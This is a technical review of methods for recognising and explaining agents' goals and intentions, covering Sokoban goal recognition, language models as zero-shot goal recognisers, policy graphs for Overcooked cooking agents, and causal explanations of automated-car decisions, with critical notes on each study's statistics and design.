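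Participants often singled out one observed action as the main support for their guess. One wrote that the player had moved above a box, so it would probably push the box down to target 2. The researchers call such an action an observational marker. Observational markers were the fourth most common of the 17 elements they counted across both games, behind objects, places and the player's future plans. When participants explained why they had rejected a goal, they also mentioned moves that counted against it and moves the player would have made if it were pursuing that goal.

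The method reproduces the markers and the unmade moves but not the plans, even though people mentioned plans more often than markers. The reason "It is standing above the box" is fairly hard to understand without the plan, "so that it can push the box down".

To check whether the method chooses the same moves as people, the researchers had three graduate students annotate 15 Sokoban scenarios. The player had to deliver one box in five of the scenarios and two boxes in the other ten, including five where it could push both at once. The annotators saw which goals Mirroring had favoured and rejected. They marked the one or two most important moves for each question and proposed a move that the player would have made if it had wanted a rejected goal.

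The method agreed fully with the annotators on "why?" in 11 of the 15 scenarios and on "why not?" in 14. The researchers also measured error as the distance between the annotators' choice and the top of the method's ranking, divided by the number of moves, so zero means the same choice. The average error was 0.10 for "why?" and 0.008 for "why not?". For the unmade moves, agreement was complete in 11 scenarios. The paper reports average agreement of 89.4%, but the 15 results it lists average 85.5%.

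In one scenario where the method and the annotators disagreed, the player could push two boxes together and walked around to their right side, from which it could push them towards the predicted targets. The method chose the last move, the eighth, which put the player in position. The annotators chose the second and seventh moves for "why?" and the second for "why not?". Alshehri and colleagues think the annotators confused the two questions. When the researchers later showed the three annotators both explanations for the disputed scenarios, all of them preferred the method's.

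The running totals could also explain the disagreement. In this scenario, the method ranks moves for "why?" in reverse order, from the eighth to the second, and for "why not?" in the order they were made. A rule that cited the last move for "why?" and the first departure for "why not?" would have given the same answers without weights. The study did not compare the method with such a rule, so its agreement with the annotators is weak evidence that people weigh moves the way the method does.

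### Whether the explanations help

In a further experiment, 65 people watched six short Sokoban clips, saw the recogniser's output and said which goal they thought the player had. About half also read explanations of the output, and that group scored higher (p = 0.03). *Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports 60 participants and a p-value of 0.05.

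Alshehri and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of better understanding. But the participants could see the recogniser's answer, so the explanations may only have made them more willing to adopt it. In fact, the 2023 paper derives a measure of trust from the same scores.

The explanations had a mixed effect on stated trust. People who read them rated the recogniser as more reliable (p = 0.03) and safer (p = 0.02), but the differences in how confident they felt and how predictable they found it were less clear (p = 0.10 and 0.18). The 2024 paper calls the last two results marginally significant, while the 2023 version, with similar figures, reports no difference. The comparison group read no explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing moves by weight of evidence works better than a simpler method.

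A larger study tested whether explanations lead to better decisions. Its 280 participants looked at maps of ships' movements, estimated how likely each ship was to be heading for each of three ports, and judged whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked unaided, and a second saw the recogniser's output. A third also read which movements supported that output, and a fourth read all of this plus information about movements the ship had not made.

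People who saw only the recogniser's output estimated the destination less accurately than people who had no help (p = 0.002). People relied on the recogniser even when it was wrong. Adding the supporting moves increased this overreliance, and then adding the moves not made reduced it. People who read the complete explanations did much better than those who saw only the output (p < 0.001), but not clearly better than those who had no help (p = 0.1), so much of the benefit came from undoing the harm caused by the output.

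Describing moves the agent didn't make probably helped because readers could check the map to see whether a ship bound for another port would have turned earlier. The supporting moves alone give readers only reasons to agree. Trust followed the same pattern, rising on all four measures for people who read the complete explanations and on none for those who read only the supporting moves.

No form of help improved decisions about sending the coast guard (p = 0.98). Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task was too demanding because participants had to consider prohibited areas, surveillance zones and lost signals at the same time. Explanations also generally made people slower.

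### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can rank goals and explain the ranking without a planner or any training on the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models do this. "Zero-shot" means the models saw no worked examples. They received the rules of a planning problem, the starting position, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. They had to give each goal a probability, name the most likely goal or goals, and explain their reasoning.

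The recogniser used for comparison relies on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include, and scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has completed. The tests covered block stacking, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck and robots moving containers at a dock, but not Sokoban. They had about 14 candidate goals on average.

In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among the goals the recogniser named as most likely. It could score 100% by naming every goal, so the table also gives precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named.

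| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

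GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own computer, did best of the four. With 10% of the actions, it was more accurate than the landmark method, partly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3. With all the actions, it named 1.3 goals and was nearly as accurate as the landmark method. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, gained about as much accuracy between 10% of the actions and all of them, but stayed well behind GPT-OSS-20B throughout.

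GPT-4o used some of the accumulating evidence, but far less than GPT-OSS-20B did. It cut its list from 4.1 goals to 1.8 while remaining equally accurate. If it had removed goals at random, its accuracy would have dropped to roughly 20%. Gusmão and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh when they conclude from its flat accuracy that it failed to use the evidence and relied on what it already knew about such problems.

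How much the models wrote may explain part of the gap. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on average, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt required the probabilities to come before the explanation, so a model that did little work before answering had no chance to follow the actions step by step. But length alone was not enough, since Qwen 3.5-9B wrote even more and often returned an empty answer.

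The prompt also did not mention that actions could be missing from the middle of the sequence, so some models drew the wrong conclusion when they noticed that a listed action was impossible after the one before it. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes declared the whole sequence impossible and refused to continue, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same probability for this reason. These failures reflect the instructions as much as the models' ability to recognise goals.

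The explanations were often a poor guide to the rankings. In one case, GPT-4o justified its scores by claiming that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. In another, it identified facts that distinguished the goals and then rated them all equally. A language model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. A weight of evidence cannot contradict the recogniser's probabilities in this way, because it is calculated from them.

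## Explaining a cooking agent from its recorded behaviour

Inverse planning and Mirroring compare an agent's moves with what a planner would do, so they need the rules of the agent's world. Intention-aware policy graphs need little more than a record of what the agent did and what happened next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested these graphs in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied them to recorded driving.

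The kitchen is a grid. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion or putting it in a pot. Three onions in a pot turn into soup after 20 steps. An agent then has to scoop the soup into a dish and carry it to the service counter. Only deliveries score points, which both agents receive.

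Most of the results come from two kitchens, Simple and Random 0. Simple is a cramped room with a single pot, where the agents easily get in each other's way. In Random 0, a counter separates the agents. The agent on the left has the onions and dishes and has to pass them across to the agent on the right, which has the pots and the service counter.

The researchers studied two trained pairs. In the first, both agents learned together by reinforcement learning. In the second, one agent (the imitator) learned to copy recorded human players, and the other (the imitator's partner) learned to work with it by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they replaced one agent of the first pair with one that acts at random.

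### Turning recorded play into a graph

A policy graph shows how an agent tends to act. Each node is a simplified state, and each arrow shows an action, the state it led to, and how often that happened. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah introduced the idea in 2017 to explain what robots do.

To build their graphs, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They described each moment with a short list of facts, such as what the agent is holding, how full each pot is, and which move would bring the agent closer to the onions or the service counter. Moments with the same facts count as the same state. They then calculated the probabilities by counting. For example, if the agent was in state s 200 times and interacted 150 of those times, P(interact | s) = 0.75.

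Anyone can check a number in the graph by tracing it back to the recorded moments it came from. The method still relies on some planning, because the game's own planner worked out which move leads towards each object.

Someone also has to choose which facts to include. A longer list describes each moment more precisely, but it spreads the recordings over more states, so each probability is estimated from fewer observations. The researchers tried four lists. The shortest leaves out the other agent, and the other three add what that agent is holding, where it is, or both.

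One way to check a list is to have a program play the game using the graph, looking up the current state and picking actions with the recorded probabilities. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) argues that if this copy scores as well as the original agent, the graph has captured the behaviour that matters for the task. A copy of the right-hand agent of the first pair in Random 0, based on the shortest list, lost about 20 of the pair's 395 points. A copy of the imitator's partner in the same kitchen lost all 108 points, and adding what the imitator was holding did not help. Once the list included the imitator's position, the copy did as well as the original.

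A list that makes the agent look more predictable is not always better. The researchers illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and picks at random between three harmless moves on red. Because green is rare, treating green and yellow as one state makes the agent's actions more predictable on average than merging yellow and red. But then the graph cannot show that the agent always goes up on green, the only move that earns it a reward. A good list must therefore be able to express the agent's possible goals.

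### Desires and the chance of fulfilling them

The graph contains habits but no goals, so a person has to propose the goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define a desire as a set of states plus the action that fulfils the desire in those states. For "serve soup", the states are those where the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, and the action is to interact. They also propose "start cooking", which means putting an onion in an empty pot, and "cook", which means adding an onion to a pot that already has some.

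The first check on a desire is how often the agent reaches one of these states and whether it then takes the action. In a third kitchen, this simple check showed that the imitator did all the work, while its partner never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires. Their average score of 102 points might have suggested that both had learned the game.

Most of the time, an agent is not about to fulfil anything. To cover those moments, the researchers calculate an intention value for each desire d in each state s:

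I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(fulfilling action | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from s to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, excluding paths on which the agent fulfils it earlier. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

The intention value is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire if it keeps behaving as it did in the recordings, whether or not it intends to.

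Suppose an agent is carrying soup and the desire is to serve it. In state s0, the agent takes action a 80% of the time, which leads to s1, and action b 20% of the time, which leads to s2. In s1 it serves the soup 90% of the time and otherwise goes to s2. From s2 it returns to s1 half the time and otherwise never succeeds. The agent could go back and forth between s1 and s2 any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths, but two equations cover them all:

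I(s1) = 0.9 + 0.1 × I(s2)

I(s2) = 0.5 × I(s1)

Substituting the second into the first gives I(s1) = 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.947, and so I(s2) = 0.474. The value in s0 is the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

I(s0) = 0.8 × I(s1) + 0.2 × I(s2) = 0.853

The researchers' algorithm reaches the same values by working backwards. It first gives s1 a value of 0.9. It passes half of that, 0.45, back to s2, then a tenth of the 0.45 back to s1, and so on. It stops following a path when the amount falls below a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

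The cutoff matters more than it seems to, because the formula has no deadline. An agent that delivers soup throughout the game will almost certainly deliver another one, whatever it is doing now. Its exact intention value for serving would be close to 1 nearly everywhere, which would explain nothing. The cutoff prevents this by dropping long, unlikely paths. For the imitator's partner in Simple, each step in the graph has about two bits of uncertainty, as if there were four equally likely ways to continue. The probability of a typical path therefore shrinks about fourfold per step and falls below the cutoff after seven steps. (Behaviour just before a delivery is probably more predictable than average, so the algorithm can follow those paths further back.)

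In practice, the intention value measures the chance of fulfilling a desire soon and by a fairly predictable route. This fits the researchers' informal description of intentions as desires they expect the agent to fulfil soon. But the cutoff for "soon" comes from a computational shortcut, and a different cutoff could produce different explanations.

### Asking what, how and why

We can use the graph to answer three questions about an agent. The simplest is "What do you intend to do?", and the answer lists every desire whose intention value reaches the commitment threshold, C. C reflects how sceptical the person asking is, not how committed the agent is. With C = 0.5, the agent in the example intends to serve soup in s0 and s1 but not in s2.

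Two measures show the effect of the threshold. Coverage is the share of time the agent spends in states with at least one attributed intention. Expected fulfilment is the average intention value in those states. The table gives both for the example, assuming that every attempt starts in s0 and ends when the agent serves the soup or fails for good.

| C | States with an attributed intention | Coverage | Expected fulfilment |
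|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | s0, s1, s2 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | s0, s1 | 87% | 90% |
| 0.9 | s1 | 42% | 95% |

A sceptical person gets fewer explanations, but the intentions in them are more likely to be fulfilled.

There are two algorithms for answering "How do you plan to do it?" The first finds the best case by repeatedly picking the next state with the highest intention value until the agent can fulfil the desire. The second samples paths according to their recorded probabilities and sorts them into successes and failures. A path fails if the intention value drops below the threshold.

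"Why did you take this action?" requires an action contribution. The method takes the average intention value after the action and subtracts the value before it. Without rounding in between, the example gives:

a: I(s1) − I(s0) = +0.095

b: I(s2) − I(s0) = −0.379

The agent therefore took action a in order to serve the soup. The formula needs an exception for the action that fulfils the desire. After delivering the soup, the agent has to start again with an empty pot or dish, so its chance of serving soon usually falls. Without the exception, delivering soup would count as a setback for serving soup.

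When the contribution isn't positive, the method checks whether the action could have been a gamble. It calculates how likely the action was to raise the intention value and how high the value would then be, and the user decides whether that is a good enough reason. If no attributed intention passes either test, the action counts as unintentional. Action b fails both tests because it always leads to s2.

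Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues introduce gambles with the example of a lottery, but their rule cannot explain why someone buys a ticket. It applies only to desires that have reached the commitment threshold, and the buyer's chance of winning is far below any sensible threshold. The rule can also classify a plain mistake as a gamble. If b led to s1 30% of the time, choosing b would still lower the intention value by 0.265 on average, but it could now count as a gamble on reaching s1, even though a leads to s1 every time.

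A published example shows a further problem with the "why" answers. In state 84 of the graph for Simple, the imitator's partner is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The intention value for serving is 0.82. The reason given for interacting with the pot is a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The increase is surprisingly small, because interacting puts the soup in the dish, which the agent must do before it can serve.

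The number is small because the method compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour in that state, which already includes the action. Unless the agent can fulfil the desire immediately, the contribution equals:

P(agent does something else) × (value after the action − average value after the other actions)

For a, this is 0.2 × (0.947 − 0.474) = 0.095. If the agent took a 99% of the time, the contribution would fall to 0.005, and if it always took a, to zero. The actions an agent takes most reliably therefore get the weakest support. Comparing a directly with b gives 0.474 however often the agent takes each action, and better explains why it chose a. An increase of 0.01 could also be due to chance in which episodes the researchers recorded, and they give no margin of error.

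*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative example using the longest list of facts. The imitator's partner is again holding a dish in front of finished soup, but the graph now records that the imitator is to the southwest, close to the dishes. The intention value for serving is only 0.505, and interacting raises it by 0.08. The researchers explain that the imitator may be about to take a dish itself, in which case its partner often leaves the serving to it. Nobody could have found this explanation in a graph built from the shortest list, because that list leaves out the imitator.

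The "how" answer for the same state makes success look more likely than it is, because the plan is based on the most favourable outcome. The plan is to interact, go right, go down and interact again. Its intention value after the first step is 0.82, but the average value after that step is 0.505 + 0.08 = 0.585. A user who saw only the plan would be too confident that the agent was about to serve. The researchers did not test with people whether any of these answers are helpful.

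### What the agents were doing

With C = 0.5 and the shortest list, the right-hand agent of the first pair in Random 0 had the best combination of coverage and expected fulfilment. It had at least one attributed intention 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 91%. The imitator's partner had lower coverage in the same position. It spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, and an agent with nothing to cook is unlikely to fulfil any of the listed desires.

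The left-hand agents in Random 0 had no attributed intentions, because they could not reach the pots or the service counter. Their actions were not necessarily aimless, since their partners could not have made soup without the onions they passed across. Adding a desire such as "put an onion on the counter" might explain much of what they did.

In Simple, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. Expected fulfilment was high for all the agents, but the servers' coverage was only about 15%. The researchers attributed the low coverage to the servers apparently being idle most of the time. The cutoff may also have contributed, since a server's next delivery is often many steps away.

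The method includes a way to find out what the list of desires is missing. The researchers plot the intention values over an episode and look for long stretches in which none reaches the threshold, or in which a high value never leads to fulfilment. They did this for one run by the imitator's partner in Random 0 and found three puzzling stretches:

- Between steps 40 and 70, it had attributed intentions to cook in both pots. It eventually used one of them, but the routes differed only in the last move, so the graph could not predict which.
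- Between steps 200 and 280, none of the listed desires explained its behaviour. Both pots held soup and the agent needed a dish, but the imitator kept passing onions.
- From about step 300, it stood near the service counter with soup in hand and an onion on the counter in front of it. It kept alternating between turning and interacting with the counter. This state had never come up in the recordings.

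In the last case, the researchers suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and got confused because it had never seen an onion there while holding soup. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by removing the onion.

Someone watching the second stretch would probably say that the agent was waiting for a dish so that it could serve the soup. The method cannot give that answer, because it relies on attainment probability and the chance of serving soon was low. Inverse planning can recognise a goal that is out of reach, as it did for the agent that wasted its only key on the way to the blue gem.

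### Likely outcomes and intended ones

High expected fulfilment is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers calculated it from the graph and did not count how often the agent fulfilled its attributed intentions in new episodes. It is also an average over states with a value of at least 0.5, so it cannot be below 50%.

The calculation assumes that what happens next depends only on the current simplified state. If the list leaves out something important, multiplying the recorded probabilities can give the wrong answer. This may have happened with the imitator's partner in Random 0. As the list grew, the copy of this agent went from scoring nothing to matching the original, so the shorter lists had missed something essential. This omission could not be detected from coverage or expected fulfilment, which barely changed as the list grew.

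The random agent also had high expected fulfilment, because if it happens to be holding soup in front of the service counter, it has a good chance of interacting before it moves away. But in Simple, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in states with an attributed intention, so coverage, unlike expected fulfilment, distinguished it from the trained agents.

But coverage is easy to inflate, because adding a desire can raise it and never lowers it. Adding more desires also has a drawback, although Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see none in the 2025 paper. Anything the agent reliably brings about will then count as an intention. For example, an agent that carries soup through a cramped kitchen may often block the other agent's way. If someone listed "block the other agent" as a desire, the method would attribute that intention to the agent carrying soup. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for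 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman in holding that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, acknowledges that the intention value mixes up how much an agent is pursuing an outcome with how feasible the outcome is. She proposes comparing it with the "potential intention", the highest value the agent could achieve if it chose all its actions with that desire in mind. This work is still in progress, but the example shows why it could help. In s2, the agent has a 0.474 chance of serving the soup, and it fails to get back to s1 half the time. The intention value is the same whether it fails because the other agent is in the way or because it chooses to give up. The potential intention would be 0.5 in the first case, so the agent is doing nearly all it can, but 1 in the second, so it is doing less than half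 of what it could.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) had already proposed a similar comparison. Its "intention-quotient" measures how close an agent comes to the best policy for reaching a goal. A high quotient counts as evidence that the agent intends the goal, and a low one as evidence that it does not.

Comparing an agent with the best policy would not solve the problem of the random agent, however, because a random agent holding soup at the service counter is already close to the best policy when it is likely to serve the soup by accident. It would be more useful to compare the agent with one that acts at random from the same state. If a trained agent served much more often than this baseline, that would be some evidence of purpose. The random agent would, by definition, do no better than the baseline.

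Policy graphs are least suited to the question "Why didn't you do something else?" The closest approach is to ask why the agent would have taken the other action and compare the answer with the one for the action it took. This fails if the agent never took the other action in that state. In the 2025 example with the dish, the recordings contained only three of the six possible actions, so the graph cannot show what would have happened if the agent had gone left.

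Even when the recordings include the other action, they can be misleading. Suppose an agent takes the long way to the service counter only when its partner is blocking the short way, and a partner standing there also cooks less. Fewer deliveries would then follow the long way, but because of the partner rather than the route. Recording the partner's position would fix this case, but there could always be another cause that nobody thought to record. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that these questions require causal knowledge that the graph lacks. In 2025 they suggested that someone with access to the environment could obtain some of it by making an agent try the actions missing from the recordings.

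## Explaining a driving decision with known and guessed goals

A researcher who has an agent's planner and a simulator of its surroundings can change something about a situation and rerun it to see what the agent would have done. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to explain the decisions of an automated car. Its method, CEMA, also reads the car's reward function, so researchers don't have to guess the car's goals. Montese and colleagues had only recordings of a car driving in cities, so they had to guess its goals.

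### How the car predicts other drivers

In the main example, the automated car is in the right-hand lane, approaching a junction where it will go straight. Another car cuts in from the left lane and slows down. The automated car then moves to the left lane, and a passenger wants to know why.

The planner that made this decision, IGP2, first had to work out where the other car was going. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it does this by inverse planning. It lists places the other driver could be heading for, such as an exit or the visible end of the road. For each destination g, it calculates the reward r₀ for the best route from where the other car started, and the reward r₁ for the best route that includes the movements observed so far. Then:

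P(g | movements) ∝ exp(β × (r₁ − r₀)) × P(g)

The researchers set β to 1. Suppose the reward is −1 per second, and a driver who is going straight on loses 3 seconds by slowing down. A driver who is turning right has to slow down anyway and loses only 0.2 seconds. If the two destinations were equally probable before the car slowed down, the probability of the right turn is now 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.050) = 0.94.

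IGP2 also adds goals to the list depending on the traffic. For example, when a driver is behind a queue, it adds the possible goal of stopping to let the automated car in.

The planner then simulates many possible futures. In each one, it samples a goal and route for every other vehicle according to their probabilities, and tries a sequence of manoeuvres for the automated car. It scores the result by travel time, smoothness and distance to the vehicle in front, with a separate value for a collision. After the simulations, it picks the manoeuvre with the highest Q-value. In the example, the other car will probably turn right slowly, so going around it saves time.

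### Changing the action or changing the traffic

In their study of how people explain driving, Gyevnar and colleagues compare two what-if statements about a car that stops for pedestrians. The first, "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped," changes the cause of the stop. The second, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them," changes the action, and only this one shows the purpose of stopping.

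CEMA covers both kinds. It rewinds the scene to before the lane change, simulates 100 futures, and records whether the car changes lanes in each. To find the purpose, it compares the components of the reward, which include travel time, acceleration and collisions:

difference = average with the lane change − average without it

The explanation starts with the component that has the largest difference. This ranking makes sense only if the components are on a common scale, because seconds and metres per second squared are not comparable. In the example, travel time had the largest difference, so the answer to the passenger is "It will decrease the time to goal."

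The difference is an action contribution, and its baseline is the futures in which the car did something else. In the cooking agents' policy graphs, the baseline included the action itself, so the most reliable actions got the weakest support. CEMA avoids that problem as long as some simulated futures lack the action. It also gives other drivers' unlikely goals and routes a little extra probability so that the simulations include them.

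CEMA uses the same subtraction as randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. In CEMA, the planner decides whether to change lanes, and it may do so mostly when the other car slows down. Suppose the other car slows down in 50 of the 100 futures, and the trip then takes 14 seconds with a lane change and 17 without. In the other 50 futures, it takes 11 seconds with a lane change and 10 without. If the planner changes lanes in 45 of the slow futures and 5 of the others, the trip averages 13.7 seconds with a lane change and 10.7 without. Changing lanes would seem to add three seconds to the trip, although it saves three whenever the other car slows down.

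CEMA didn't make this mistake in the published example, probably because its search for a purpose rewinds only to just before the lane change, after the other car has cut in. Comparing both actions in the same simulated traffic would be safer.

To find out what prompted the lane change, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the car's previous action. It describes the other vehicles by simple features, such as "slower than us" or "decelerating", and fits a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as the causes. This follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing what correlates with the outcome.

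The method considers the periods before and after the start of the lane change separately, because the same feature can have opposite effects at different times. In the example, the other car was faster when it cut in and slower afterwards. If the passenger asks why changing lanes saves time, the answer is that the other car will be slower. If the other car hadn't cut in, the automated car would have gone straight.

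CEMA developed from *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), which explained the same planner's decisions only in terms of high-level manoeuvres. A program turns CEMA's results into grammatical sentences. The researchers translated the passengers' questions into a machine-readable form by hand.

The researchers tested CEMA in four scenarios, and its answers agreed with explanations that Albrecht and colleagues had already written for them. The two teams overlap, so the agreement shows that CEMA can recover the reasons the planner's designers gave. The main causes CEMA found stayed the same when the researchers added more vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scenario.

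The causes also changed little when the researchers made the predictions about other drivers almost uniform. This stability is useful if predictions are unreliable, but it suggests that readers can learn little from the explanations about how sure the car was of the other driver's goal.

### CEMA's explanations against human ones

For comparison, Gyevnar and colleagues used the 25 best explanations that people had written for each scenario in their study of how people explain driving. Another 200 people each watched two scenarios and rated ten explanations per scenario from 1 to 5. Half of them saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that they came from the car.

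The table gives the average ratings estimated by the researchers' statistical model, for people with no experience of automated driving.

| Source of the explanation | CEMA's explanations marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA | 3.31 | 3.09 |
| People | 3.15 | 3.10 |

By the paper's estimates, CEMA's explanations and the human ones did equally well when they were not marked. The main text says that CEMA's did significantly better, but the coefficient given for this, −0.22, is how much the ratings of CEMA's own explanations fell without the marking.

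Matching the ratings of hand-picked human explanations is still a respectable result. But the raters saw only a video and did not know the car's destination, so they could have rated a plausible but wrong explanation just as highly.

People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations scored 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale than people who answered beforehand. Everyone read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, so we cannot attribute this increase to CEMA. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted automated cars more, but they may have already trusted the cars before reading the explanations.

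### Letting a language model run the simulations

The researchers also tried ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, on written descriptions of the four scenarios. It identified the causes in two of them. In another, the automated car turned without giving way because an approaching car had stopped for someone else, but ChatGPT insisted that the automated car should have given way.

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) instead gave language models a simulator. In their method, AXIS, a language model receives the user's question and a record of the scene. It can then add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing at a given time. The simulator returns the resulting movements and the automated car's rewards, and the model writes a provisional explanation. This repeats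 until the model decides it has enough information, up to a maximum of ten rounds.

The test used 22 questions across ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation matched an expert's. It also used each explanation to pick the car's goal and its next action, each from four options. The table compares explanations written with and without the simulator.

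| Model | Correctness | Goals right, out of 22 | Next actions right, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

(The counts follow from the reported percentages. The paper's text names o1 as one of the models, but its results list o4-mini.)

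The gains in correctness are probably too high, because the researchers scored AXIS on the round whose explanation did best on correctness and evaluator preference combined, while the models without a simulator got one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts raises the score even if the simulations are useless. The goal predictions are better evidence because they played no part in this choice. With no explanation, Claude picked the right goal 56% of the time, or about 12 out of 22. Four of the five models did better than that with the simulator, but by only two to four questions. No people rated the explanations.

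The models' answers about the lane change also show that removing a vehicle can't establish why the automated car responded to it. DeepSeek-R1 found that the automated car stayed in its lane if the other car was gone, and concluded that it had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid that car. Llama wrote that the automated car was probably avoiding a conflict or making room. For the same scenario, CEMA answered that changing lanes saved time. Without the other car, there is no danger and no delay, so the simulation fits both purposes. The rewards can distinguish them, because changing lanes to avoid danger should mean fewer collisions, while changing lanes to save time should mean a shorter trip.

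In another scenario, the automated car turns at a crossroads and hits a car that had slowed down as if to turn left but then drove straight on. To explain this collision, a user needs to know that the planner inferred the wrong goal for the other driver. IGP2 calculates a probability for each of the other driver's possible goals, but AXIS passes only movements, manoeuvres and rewards to the language model, which has to guess what the planner inferred.

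### Guessing goals from 830 recorded drives

Montese and colleagues applied intention-aware policy graphs to 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes that last about 20 seconds each. The paper describes the recorded car as autonomous but does not identify the system that drove it, and in one place refers to "the driver". The method would work the same way for software or a person.

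Eleven features describe each state. Five are the car's speed, steering, position in its lane, distance along the lane, and direction at the next junction. The other six record whether there is a stop or yield area, a crosswalk, a traffic light, a pedestrian, a cyclist or motorcyclist, or another relevant object ahead. The researchers worked out the actions, such as braking or turning left, from the car's speed, acceleration and steering.

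They then listed desires that the car might have. The safe ones were keeping to its lane, changing lanes, turning, and slowing down for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The unsafe ones were ignoring stop signs, pedestrians, or cyclists and motorcyclists. As with the cooking agents, a desire counts as an intention in a state if, according to the graph, the car has at least a 50% chance of fulfilling it.

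| Desire | Share of time with the intention | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Slow down for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Ignore pedestrians at medium or high speed | Rare | 85.5% |
| Ignore pedestrians at low speed | Rare | 78.9% |

Most of the coverage comes from keeping to the lane, which is what cars do most of the time. Fulfilment for turning may be high partly because the state already includes which way the car will go at the junction. The paper does not explain how the researchers knew the direction. If they took it from what the car did next, the graph predicts the turn partly from the turn itself.

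The nuScenes map doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed every light was red. Expected fulfilment for slowing down at lights was 83.6%, and they suggest the remaining cases were mostly green lights. But the missing colour affects the fulfilled cases too. Suppose half the lights are red, and a careful driver always brakes for red and never for green. The graph would show a 50% chance of braking near a light, the same as for a driver who brakes at random half the time. The graph therefore can't show whether the car ever ran a red light, and it can attribute an intention to brake to a car that is correctly driving through a green light.

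To study visibility, the researchers built separate graphs for day, night, rain and dry weather. Rain made little difference to the stop-sign desires. By day, the car intended to slow down for a stop sign 2.6% of the time and to ignore one 3.6% of the time. At night, both figures were zero. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may have been worse at night, the labels may be inaccurate, or the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs.

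By definition, a car moving near a stop sign either brakes or does something else, so at least one of the two intentions has a value of 0.5 or more in every such state. If neither ever appeared, the night graph contained no such states, and the car's behaviour at stop signs after dark is unknown. Poor vision is an unlikely cause of their absence, because the stop areas seem to come from the map, which is the same at night.

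### Driving on is not the same as ignoring

The car fulfils the "ignore pedestrians" desire if it is moving at medium or high speed, its front camera detects a pedestrian anywhere in the drivable area, and it does anything other than brake. The pedestrian could be far ahead or in another lane, but the state records only that one is present, so the graph treats driving past someone at a safe distance the same as driving at someone who is crossing. The results therefore show much less than the paper claims when it describes them as cases in which the vehicle "intentionally ignores humans".

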